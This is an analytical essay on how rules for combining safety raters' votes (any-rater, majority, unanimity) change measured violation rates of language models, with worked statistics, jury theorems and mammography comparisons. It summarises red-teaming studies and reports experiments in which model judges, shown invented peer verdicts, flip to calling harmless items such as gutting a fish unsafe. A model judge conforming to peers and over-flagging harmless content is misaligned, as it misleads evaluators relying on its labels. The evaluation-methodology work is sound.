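The human raters disagreed about items on which at least four of five language models had agreed, so near-unanimity among model judges is a poor predictor of agreement among people.

### Two annotators and a model judge

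With two raters, the any-rater rate is the share of responses that either rater flagged, and the unanimity rate is the share that both flagged. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether responses from seven open-weight models complied with a malicious intent. Of the 1,050 prompt-response pairs, one annotator marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

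The two annotators agreed on 92.57% of the pairs and disagreed on 78. At least one of them flagged (161 + 103 + 78) / 2 = 171 pairs, and both flagged 93. The first annotator alone flagged 68 pairs, and the second alone flagged 10. Even with agreement above 92%, the any-rater rate is 16.3%, almost twice the unanimity rate of 8.9%, which for two raters is also the majority rate.

Mishra and colleagues also ran a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same pairs, and it marked 163 as harmful. All three raters agreed on 948 pairs. With the agreement figures for each pair of raters, this is enough to work out what happens if the model judge counts as a third rater:

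| Raters | Any-rater | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Two people and the model judge | 17.7–18.6% | 13.2–15.0% | 8.0–8.9% |

Adding a model judge to the two human annotators barely changes the any-rater and unanimity rates, but it raises the majority rate by roughly half or more. Under the majority rule, a disagreement between the two people counted as safe. The model judge breaks these ties, and it usually agrees with the annotator who flags more responses. An evaluator who added the judge and still called the rule "majority vote" would report a clear increase in harm from the same responses.

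### Why the rule matters more in some datasets

A gap in percentage points can look small because most responses are obviously safe. The last column of this table avoids this by including only responses with at least one flag and showing the share that raters disagreed on.

| Ratings | Any-rater | Majority | Unanimity | Flagged responses that are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (estimate for three raters) | 63% | 28% | 8% | 88% |
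| Medical answers, three equity experts | 45–52% | 7–21% | 0–7% | 87–100% |
| Medical answers, three physicians | 20–21% | 1–4% | 0–1% | 94–100% |
| Mishra and colleagues, two people | 16.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 46% |
| *SimpleSafetyTests*, three raters | 24–26% | 20.3% | 15–18% | 32–35% |

The physicians' gap of about 20 points is much smaller than the equity experts', but hardly any of the responses physicians flagged were flagged by all three raters. In both groups, agreement was only slightly better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.09 for the physicians and 0.12 for the equity experts.

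Written guidelines are one likely reason for the differences. *SimpleSafetyTests* describes its approach as prescriptive, meaning that annotators apply the guidelines and set their own beliefs aside. The guidelines were revised over several rounds of testing to settle disputes about edge cases, and the annotators had training in labelling dangerous content. Aroyo and colleagues instead wanted to record how differently people see safety. They recruited raters from many backgrounds and gave each of them 16 safety questions, any one of which was enough for a flag.

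The medical study gives some idea of how much the wording can matter. With an earlier rating form, at least one of three physicians reported bias in about half of the answers (121) to the same 240 questions. With the final form, the any-rater rate was about 20%. The forms differed in several ways, so this doesn't show which change lowered the rate.

A written rule does not guarantee agreement, however. The *BabelSafe* raters had the rule in front of them, and Mishra and colleagues had reduced the task to a single question, yet one annotator flagged 56% more pairs than the other. Professional expertise does not guarantee agreement either, as the physicians and equity experts show. Experts who have not agreed on how to treat edge cases can each apply a different but defensible standard.

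The content being rated also matters. The prompts in *SimpleSafetyTests*, such as asking how to make a bomb, are ones almost any model should refuse, and the paper describes them as clear-cut. In DICES, much of the disagreement concerns milder material. Movva and colleagues looked at 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe and GPT-4 called safe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply. Raters without a policy on whether chatbots should give such advice have to decide for themselves.

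Agreement in DICES also varies by topic. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between crowd and expert ratings for violent or gory conversations and 0.25 for personal insults and similar content. Each topic covers few conversations (about seven for violence), so the exact figures are unreliable.

*SimpleSafetyTests* and DICES differ in guidelines, training and content, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributes. *BabelSafe* comes closer to isolating the effect of content because its raters followed the same procedure for every kind of item. Their votes contradicted the label more than twice as often on borderline responses as on seed queries. The choice of rule should therefore matter more for borderline cases than for simple prompts, even with the same instructions and pool of raters.

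Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, compared ways of aggregating safety labels from demographically diverse annotators and found that the contradictions between annotators remained under the existing methods. Clearer guidelines can prevent some disagreements, but for the rest, an evaluator still has to choose whose judgement becomes the label.

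## Which rule is most accurate when raters make mistakes?

Suppose that every response is either safe or unsafe, and that raters sometimes misjudge which. Some researchers deny that contested responses have a single true label, but the assumption suits clear cases such as bomb-making instructions. Evaluators can then miss an unsafe response by counting it as safe, or raise a false alarm by counting a safe response as unsafe. Lowering k reduces misses but adds false alarms.

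### Sensitivity and specificity

A rater's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the rater flags. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that the rater passes. Both are needed to judge a rater's accuracy, since a rater who flags every response has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

A rule has a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a rater does. Suppose n raters each have sensitivity s and specificity c and make mistakes independently. Substituting s for the flag probability p in the earlier formulas for independent votes gives a rule's sensitivity, and substituting 1 − c for p gives its false-alarm rate, which is one minus its specificity. For example, the any-rater rule has a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − s)^n and a specificity of c^n.

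Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses (2%) are unsafe and the other 9,800 are safe. Three independent raters each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Violation rate | Truly unsafe share of "unsafe" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 80% | 95% | 40 | 490 | 6.5% | 25% |
| Any-rater | 99.2% | 85.7% | 2 | 1,398 | 16.0% | 12% |
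| Majority | 89.6% | 99.3% | 21 | 71 | 2.5% | 72% |
| Unanimity | 51.2% | 99.99% | 98 | 1 | 1.0% | 99% |

The any-rater rule gives a violation rate eight times the true rate, even though each rater correctly labels 95% of safe responses. There are 49 safe responses for every unsafe one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are unsafe responses.

When 2% of responses are unsafe, the majority rule makes the fewest errors in total, with 92 compared to 99 for unanimity. If only 1% were unsafe, unanimity would make fewer errors than the majority rule, about 50 compared to about 82.

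The majority rate of 2.5% is also more accurate than the individual labels behind it, because the 21 misses cancel some of the 71 false alarms. Errors cancel with real judges too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a model judge whose 8 false positives and 16 false negatives moved the overall rate by only four percentage points. An evaluator who only wants the rate may accept such errors, but one who wants to use the labels to train a filter or to find and read the dangerous responses should not.

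The number of flags is more informative than the label. In the example, a response with three flags has a 98.8% probability of being unsafe, and one with two flags has a 52% probability. With one flag, the probability is 1.4%, which is lower than the 2% for a response that nobody has rated. This is because a flag is 16 times as likely on an unsafe response as on a safe one (80% against 5%), but a "safe" vote is 4.75 times as likely on a safe response as on an unsafe one (95% against 20%), and two "safe" votes together outweigh one flag.

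### Recovering the true rate

If evaluators know a rule's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the violation rate. Let π be the true share of unsafe responses, V the violation rate, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity of the rule. Unsafe responses contribute Se × π to V, and safe ones contribute (1 − Sp)(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (V + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

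Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. For the any-rater rule in the example, it gives (0.1596 + 0.8574 − 1) / (0.992 + 0.8574 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. It also gives 2% for the majority and unanimity rules.

The correction therefore removes the disagreement between the rules if Se and Sp are right. Evaluators must estimate both on a calibration set, a sample of responses whose true labels they know from a more trusted source. The next table shows what the formula gives for the same votes when the evaluator is slightly wrong about the individual raters. The true rate is still 2%.

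| Rule | Specificity taken as 94% | Specificity taken as 96% | Sensitivity taken as 75% | Sensitivity taken as 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rater | −1.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Majority | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Unanimity | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity can make the any-rater estimate badly wrong. Measuring one rater's specificity to within a point, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,800 responses known to be safe. Calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points. The model judge, GPT-5.4, correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With 94 dissimilar pairs, the standard error of that specificity is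 1.8 points. The paper rightly uses resampling to include this uncertainty in its confidence intervals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate, and a way to build the calibration set that makes the interval shorter.

Negative estimates occur in practice. In the study of recommenders, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also fails when a judge flags nothing, because with V = 0 the corrected rate cannot be above zero, whatever the specificity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the automated check reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

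The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, measures how well the rule separates unsafe responses from safe ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when this denominator is small. The paper also notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. This assumption fails if the judge misses more of the harm in subtle, fluent answers than in crude ones, which might well happen.

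Even when sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are known exactly, some rules estimate the rate of unsafe responses more precisely than others. In the example, with 1,000 responses, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points under the any-rater rule and about 0.6 under the majority and unanimity rules. The any-rater rule produces so many false alarms that chance variation in their number makes the estimate much less precise.

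### What a miss has to cost

Counting errors equally is seldom right. A missed recipe for a nerve agent may matter far more than a false alarm that costs somebody ten minutes of rereading. Let R be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A response with j flags out of n should count as unsafe if

R × π/(1 − π) × (s/(1 − c))^j × ((1 − s)/c)^(n − j) > 1.

The first two factors are the relative cost and the odds that a response is unsafe before anyone votes. The third raises the odds once for each flag, and the fourth lowers them once for each "safe" vote. The left side rises with j, so a cutoff always exists, and the best k is the smallest j that satisfies the inequality.

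For a single flag in the example, the inequality is R × (1/49) × 16 × (0.2/0.95)² > 1, which requires R to be at least about 69. The table of errors gives the same answer more directly. Moving from the majority rule to the any-rater rule catches 19 more unsafe responses and adds 1,327 false alarms, or about 69 for each extra catch. The majority rule is best when R is between 0.9 and 69, and unanimity when R is lower than that. (Beyond a ratio of about 5,250, it would be best to declare every response unsafe without asking anyone.)

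The figure of 69 depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are. With the same three raters:

| Truly unsafe responses | Majority beats unanimity if R is above | Any-rater beats majority if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.7 | 281 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 69 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 13 |
| 33% | 0.04 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.4 |

If attackers succeed half the time, an evaluator who considers a miss only slightly worse than a false alarm should use the any-rater rule, which declares a response unsafe when a single rater flags it. For a well-defended model tested on ordinary prompts, the rule makes sense only if the evaluator considers a miss far worse than a false alarm. The any-rater rule therefore becomes less suitable as a model improves from one version to the next.

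Adding raters also weakens the case for acting on one flag. With ten raters and 2% unsafe responses, a lone flag comes with nine "safe" votes, and the any-rater rule is best only if a miss is about 3.8 million times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator with R = 70 should use k = 1 with three raters but k = 4 with ten. For large panels with these error rates, the best k approaches 36% of the raters, regardless of R. This is below half because a flag from these raters is stronger evidence than a "safe" vote.

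### What the theory of voting adds

The idea that a vote can correct individual errors goes back to Condorcet's work of 1785. *A Generalized Condorcet Jury Theorem with Two Independent Probabilities of Error* (Kirstein and v. Wangenheim, 2010) restates his theorem for an odd number of independent voters who are each right with the same probability q. If q is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, larger groups do better than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), so if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Condorcet already noted that different quorums may be needed when one kind of error does more harm than another.

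In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, the economists Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derived the best voting threshold from the voters' ability, the size of the group and any prior bias towards the status quo. In *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) covered voters whose ability depends on which answer is true. Analysing safety raters requires the second version, because recognising a harmful response and clearing a harmless one are different skills.

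The choice of rule matters most when harm is hard to see. Kirstein and v. Wangenheim show that if voters recognise one of two possible states less than half the time, adding more voters eventually makes majority decisions worse. For example, if each rater independently recognises only 40% of subtly unsafe responses, a majority rule catches 35% of them with three raters and 27% with nine. The any-rater rule catches 78% with three raters.

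Real panels can be in this position. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of experts with the DICES crowd, the majority of 104 raters would have a specificity of 92% and a sensitivity of only 40% if the experts' labels were the truth. If that many raters were independent and each right more often than not, Condorcet's theorem would predict near-perfect labels. So either most individual raters did not recognise what the experts objected to, or the raters shared their mistakes.

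*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measures the benefit of lowering k, the number of votes needed to reject an output, with 14 model judges that rarely rejected anything. Requiring a majority caught 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Requiring only four votes caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Most invalid outputs still got through, so lowering k only partly made up for lenient judges. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

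When raters differ in skill, counting flags throws information away. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, show that the best rule gives each voter a weight, which in the notation used here is

ln [ s × c / ((1 − s)(1 − c)) ].

Each rater in the example has a weight of 4.3, while an expert with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would have a weight of 7.5. If this expert replaced one of the three raters, the any-rater rule would treat a lone flag the same way whoever raised it. A lone flag from the expert would justify an "unsafe" label when R is above 12. A lone flag from one of the other two would require R to be above 288, because the expert had passed the response.

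Raters who know the rule may also adapt to it, for example by withholding a doubtful flag when one flag is enough to declare a response unsafe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that such strategic voting can change the group's decisions but not which k is best, as long as all voters want the correct answer and each holds a plain yes-or-no opinion. They also give a counterexample with a voter who sometimes leans only slightly to one side. Safety raters are often this unsure, so the result is of limited use for safety rating.

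### When raters make the same mistakes

All the calculations so far assume independent errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this assumption is in tension with the assumption that voters are competent. For example, safety guidelines make individual raters more accurate, but if the guidelines omit a type of harm, every rater who follows them will probably miss it.

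There is strong evidence that model judges do not make errors independently. When all nine models in the panel that Kohli studied gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% predicted under independence, and the best single model did about as well (71.8%). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. They also found stronger dependence among highly accurate frontier models, including models from different companies, so using more accurate judges does not solve the problem.

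Neither study used safety labels, but *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) did. Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged items from six safety datasets, and an item counted as unsafe if at least four of them flagged it. When the models answered alone, their average false-alarm rate was 36.4%, and majority voting lowered it to 21.6%. If their errors had been independent, voting would have lowered it to 8.6%, but the average correlation between the models' false alarms was 0.33.

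A correlation of that size would change the 2% example a great deal. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models correlated errors with the beta-binomial distribution, which described varying flag probabilities earlier. The next table applies this distribution separately to safe and unsafe responses. Each rater still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, but the raters' votes now have a correlation of one third within each group.

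| Rule | Violation rate, independent | Violation rate, correlated | Truly unsafe share, independent | Truly unsafe share, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rater | 16.0% | 12.1% | 12% | 16% |
| Majority | 2.5% | 5.2% | 72% | 32% |
| Unanimity | 1.0% | 2.2% | 99% | 57% |

When raters' errors are correlated, the majority and unanimity rules lose most of their protection against false alarms, because if one rater mistakes a safe response for an unsafe one, the others often do too. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, unanimity produces the fewest errors. The majority rule is best only when R is between about 6 and 30. The any-rater rule is best when R is above 30, compared with 69 without correlation.

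Correlated errors also make the Rogan-Gladen correction inaccurate if the evaluator calculates a rule's sensitivity and specificity from those of single raters, assuming independence. For the majority rate of 5.2%, the correction would then estimate a true rate of 5.0% instead of 2%. The evaluator can avoid this assumption by running the whole panel on the calibration set and measuring the rule's sensitivity and specificity directly.

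Hu and Qu's main experiment tests for a different failure. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong label. In the control condition, the six peers abstained. One item, from a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they answered alone, but unsafe after reading that the six peers had called it unsafe.

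| Condition | Average model's false-alarm rate | Majority's false-alarm rate | Majority's rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The message in the last row raised the models' own false-alarm rates so far that even independent votes at those rates would have produced a majority for "unsafe" nearly every time, so a failure of independence does not explain the result. Majority voting amplifies errors that most voters make instead of correcting them. Requiring unanimity would have prevented only some of these false alarms. The six models cast an average of 5.25 flags on each harmless item and never fewer than four, so they must have unanimously flagged between 25% and 62.5% of these items.

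Misses hardly changed under the majority rule, rising from 6.3% to 7.7%, although the average model's misses rose from 8.2% to 22.1%. The models followed peers who said "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but followed peers who said "safe" only 16.8% of the time. Hu and Qu wrote the peer messages, so the experiment shows what can happen when judges see each other's views but doesn't measure how often it happens. Newer models did not reliably resist peer influence. GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 12% to 58% of the harmless items it had first called safe, depending on the dataset, while the older GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict on 8% to 20%.

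### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening uses these rules on a large scale, and biopsies can show which reader was right. In many programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. A programme can recall a woman for further tests if either reader finds the mammogram suspicious, which is the any-rater rule with n = 2, or it can send disagreements to arbitration.

Arbitration by a third rater gives the same result as a majority of three, provided that the third rater judges each response as they would have without knowing that the first two disagreed. It takes much less work than having all three rate every response. In the 2% example, the first two raters would disagree on only 10% of responses, so the third could skip the rest.

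*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) analysed a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* (Yee) reports that 11 centres used a third reader for disagreements and 22 used a consensus process.

| Who is recalled | Women | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose first reader objected | 38,295 | 4.76% |
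| Women with an objection from either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

Arbitration cut recalls by a third compared with the either-reader rule. The recall rate was also lower than the first reader's alone, yet double reading found more cancers. Of the 7,055 cancers, 627 (8.9%) were spotted only by the second reader. In the 2% example, a majority of three likewise makes fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one rater. The systematic review *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) also found that double reading with arbitration raises detection and lowers recall.

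The English records don't show how many cancers arbitration dismissed, because women the centres did not recall had no follow-up tests at that point. The cancers that only the second reader found also seem to have been milder on average. They were smaller, and 30.5% of them were an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. Some of these early cancers might never have caused harm.

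*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* provides data for a direct estimate of how many false alarms a second reader adds for each extra cancer found. Among 99,013 screens, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Also recalling women when only the second reader objected added 612 recalls, which found 82 more cancers and produced 530 false alarms. That is 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, so the additional recalls are worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 6.5 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would accept that ratio, but the ratio of 69 in the 2% example is harder to justify. Evaluators can only learn their own ratio by checking a sample of the responses that a single rater flagged.

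In that study the second reader did not know the first reader's opinion. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) examined 106,093 Dutch screens for which the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, although readers tried to decide before looking. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have given a recall rate of 1.39% and a sensitivity of 68.8%. Discussing disagreements until the readers reached consensus gave 1.36% and 68.6%, and the choice between the two rules affected 25 women.

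Such close agreement may be a sign that one reader is copying the other. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found that second readers who knew the first reader's decision seemed to copy some of the recalls. A copied recall looks like agreement, so the case never reaches arbitration, and the woman goes for tests based on only one reader's opinion.

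## Why do red-team evaluations often count one flag and refusal benchmarks a majority?

There is only weak published evidence that red-team evaluations tend to count one flag and refusal benchmarks a majority. In the best-documented red-team evaluation that counts a single flag, only one person judged each response. Several other red-team evaluations use majorities, and some refusal benchmarks rely on one rater. The choice matches the purpose of the evaluation somewhat better, since people searching for failures tend to act on one person's judgement, while those measuring how often failures occur are more likely to collect several votes.

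### Four ways for one flag to decide

An evaluation that counts a single flag may be doing any of four things:

- using one rater in all, whose vote is the label;
- using several raters and accepting an objection from any of them, which is the any-rater rule;
- checking the response against several harm categories and failing it for any one of them;
- scoring a whole conversation by its worst turn.

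With one rater, the any-rater, majority and unanimity rules all give the same label, so there is no choice of rule to explain. The any-rater rule becomes stricter as evaluators add raters, the category rule as they add categories, and the worst-turn rule as conversations get longer. If a rater wrongly sees a breach of each category in 1% of safe responses, independently of the other categories, then with ten categories the rater flags 9.6% of safe responses. If each turn of a conversation has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the worst-turn rule flags 34% of four-turn conversations, even with a single rater who judges every turn perfectly.

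Evaluators can also combine a one-flag rule with a majority vote. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a response counts as unsafe if it triggers at least one item on a safety rubric and no exemption applies. This rule applies to rubric items rather than raters, and three experts set the human reference labels by majority vote. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for building safety filters, three language models judged each response. The majority decided whether the response was unsafe, but the list of harm categories includes every category that any of the models named.

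### Red teams with one rating per attack

The best-documented example of using a single rater per conversation is an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a model to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and chose the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many opportunities to find a bad response. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. By this measure, about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

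The study also scored each conversation by its worst response. Ganguli and colleagues trained a preference model to predict which of two responses the workers would consider less harmful, used it to score every response in a conversation, and kept the lowest score. They chose the lowest as a lower bound on how harmless the model is, but found that using the average instead made no significant difference to their results. This may be because most conversations had only one to four turns.

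Larger models were not clearly easier or harder to attack by the attackers' own ratings, but by the worst-turn scores, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. This comparison does not isolate the effect of counting the worst turn, because the two measures also use different raters.

A self-rating depends on one person's idea of success. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined, and about 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, so a small group's standards determined most of the ratings. The main results still held when the researchers accounted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill.

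To see whether other people would agree with the attackers, the researchers drew 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers rate each attack. For the attacker and three reviewers together, Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The reviewers therefore agreed somewhat more with one another than with the attackers, who knew what they had been trying to achieve.

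With a kappa of 0.55, the choice of rule can change the measured rate a lot. If the reviewers considered 35% of the attacks successful, as the attackers did, the earlier formula for three raters implies split votes on about 31% of the conversations, so the any-rater rate would be about 31 percentage points higher than the unanimity rate. If they considered only 20% successful, the gap would still be about 22 points.

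The work of collecting more ratings is enough to explain why Ganguli and colleagues used a single one. Three reviews of every attack would have taken nearly 117,000 judgements, and they also worried about exposing reviewers to disturbing conversations. We need not assume that they chose one flag for fear of missing harm. They listed what counts as a successful attack among the questions the field had yet to settle. They also doubted whether crowdworkers could judge answers about building bombs or making methamphetamine, and more votes from equally unqualified people would not solve that problem.

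*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives some idea of how reliable single ratings are. People first labelled responses as jailbroken (meaning that an attack had got past the model's safeguards) or not, in a single pass. An automated evaluator disagreed with 84 of these labels. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses without seeing either verdict:

| First human label | Evaluator's verdict | Responses | First label confirmed | First label reversed |
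|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | Not jailbroken | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| Not jailbroken | Jailbroken | 10 | 8 | 2 |

A second review reversed about a fifth of the disputed labels, and most of the reversed labels had been false alarms. The review covered only labels that the evaluator disputed, so the share of wrong labels overall is probably lower, and any changes could only bring the human labels closer to the evaluator's verdicts.

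### Majorities in adversarial tests

Google's tests for *LaMDA* were adversarial too, but one rater's objection was not enough to make a response count as unsafe. The test set contained 1,458 turns from dialogues in which crowdworkers had tried to make the model break a list of safety objectives. The model generated a response to each turn, and three raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the response violated each objective. A response counted as safe only if at least two of the three answered "no" on every objective.

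This rule takes a majority separately for each objective, then fails the response if any objective fails. It can be stricter or more lenient than a majority of the raters who object to something:

| Votes on one response | Label under the LaMDA rule | Label if two raters must answer "yes" to something |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters answer "maybe" on the same objective; all other answers are "no" | unsafe | safe |
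| One rater answers "yes" on one objective; all other answers are "no" | safe | safe |
| Each rater answers "yes" on a different objective; all other answers are "no" | safe | unsafe |

In the last row, all three raters think the response violates some objective, so even a unanimity rule across raters would label it unsafe. But each objective has two "no" answers, so the response passes under the LaMDA rule.

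Google counted "maybe" against the model when it measured quality as well as safety. A response counted as sensible, specific or interesting only if at least three of five raters answered "yes". Treating "maybe" this way in safety ratings therefore doesn't necessarily show a special fear of missing harm.

Meta's 2023 evaluation of its Llama 2 chat models is a clearer example of an adversarial test that used a majority rule. Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 623 were conversations with several turns. Three annotators rated each response from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (no violation and very helpful). Meta counted a response as a violation if at least two of them rated it 1 or 2.

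Meta also ran a red team of more than 350 people on the same models, and each participant rated the degree of risk in their own dialogues. To track progress, Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. It measures how quickly people find failures, and it can't be converted into a violation rate because there is no total number of responses to divide by. The project's published violation rate was instead determined by a majority of three raters.

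A more recent search for failures also uses a majority. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for ordinary instructions that lead AI agents operating a computer to do unintended damage. An automatic evaluator flags the harmful runs. To check it, three annotators examined runs it had flagged and runs it had passed, and decided by majority vote whether each verdict was right.

None of these evaluations from 2025 and 2026 uses the any-rater rule to decide whether a response is unsafe. The medical study by Pfohl and colleagues uses it for bias, but also reports a majority rate. The rule may be more common in private evaluations. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that companies that run red teams have strong reasons not to share their findings, and they may keep their labelling rules unpublished for the same reasons.

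### What refusal benchmarks do

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a well-known refusal benchmark, doesn't use voting. It tests models on 440 unsafe requests from 44 categories. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses as fulfilling or refusing the request, with one person labelling each response. The team fine-tuned a small language model on 2,640 of these labels. That model alone classifies responses as refusals or not, and the published rates for 56 models are based on its classifications.

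One label per response is a reasonable choice here, because the six researchers rarely disagreed. On a shared sample of 100 responses, the average kappa between pairs was 0.905. About 30% of all their labels were "fulfilment". Together, these figures imply that two researchers would disagree on about 4% of responses and three would split on about 6%. With three raters per response, switching between the any-rater and unanimity rules would therefore change the rate by about six points. The choice of rule matters much more for the red-team conversations at Anthropic, where the same calculation gave 22 to 31 points.

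The choice of judge can matter even where people agree. The fine-tuned judge had a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels. The classifiers from HarmBench and WildGuard, two other model-safety projects, had kappas of only 0.53 and 0.61 when Xie and colleagues tested them. Those classifiers may define harm differently, so the low figures do not mean they are bad at their own task.

In *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), three annotators independently judged 5,634 responses from six models to 939 risky questions, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label, instead of voting. They considered 193 responses harmful (3.4%), ranging from 3 for LLaMA-2 to 85 for ChatGLM2. The final labels are unanimous, but the unanimity rule would have automatically declared any initially split response safe. Discussion can settle a split either way, and one person with a good argument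 can persuade the other two.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) applies a majority rule to prompts rather than responses. To separate requests for working malicious code from requests for knowledge about attacks, five language models, each from a different developer, classified 3,133 prompts, and three matching votes decided the label. The models were unanimous on 69.3% of the prompts. Kappa was 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts for which all five gave a usable answer.

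The paper's stated rule requires three votes, but its tally shows that two votes decided some of the prompts on which two models gave no usable answer. An evaluator who specifies a majority of five therefore needs to say what happens when there are only three or four votes.

Majority voting is far from standard even in this narrow field. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. None reported an agreement statistic such as Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. Some relied on labels from their creators alone, some on the origin of the prompts or an outside check such as a list of scam websites, and others on automated scoring. The review also describes a vote of three out of five, or something similar, as a shared feature of credible work with model judges, but this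 is better read as a recommendation than as a description of the 13 collections.

Grouping these tests by how they produce a label shows how little the type of test predicts the rule:

| Who decides | Red-team and other adversarial tests | Refusal and other fixed-prompt benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One rater or a single pass | Ganguli and colleagues; *AI Security Leaderboard*, apart from disputed labels | Xie and colleagues |
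| Any of several raters | – | – |
| A majority of raters | *LaMDA*, separately for each objective; Meta's Llama 2 tests; *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, to check its evaluator | *SimpleSafetyTests*; Young and Moody, for prompts only |
| Discussion | – | Wang and colleagues on Do-Not-Answer |

The table covers about ten evaluations that are not a random sample, so it cannot show how common each practice is. It does show that red-team evaluations and refusal benchmarks both use single raters in some cases and majorities in others.

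### Does a search for failures call for one flag?

The usual argument for counting a single flag is that a red team wants to know whether a failure exists. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, one real example proves it. A missed failure might never get fixed, while a false alarm only takes time to recheck.

This is a good argument for re-examining every flagged response, but a weaker one for counting them all as unsafe. To show that a failure exists, a red team needs an example that holds up when checked, and it will lose credibility with the developers responsible for fixes if it reports false alarms as failures. The any-rater rule works well for choosing which responses to check, and a stricter rule or an expert can then determine the final label.

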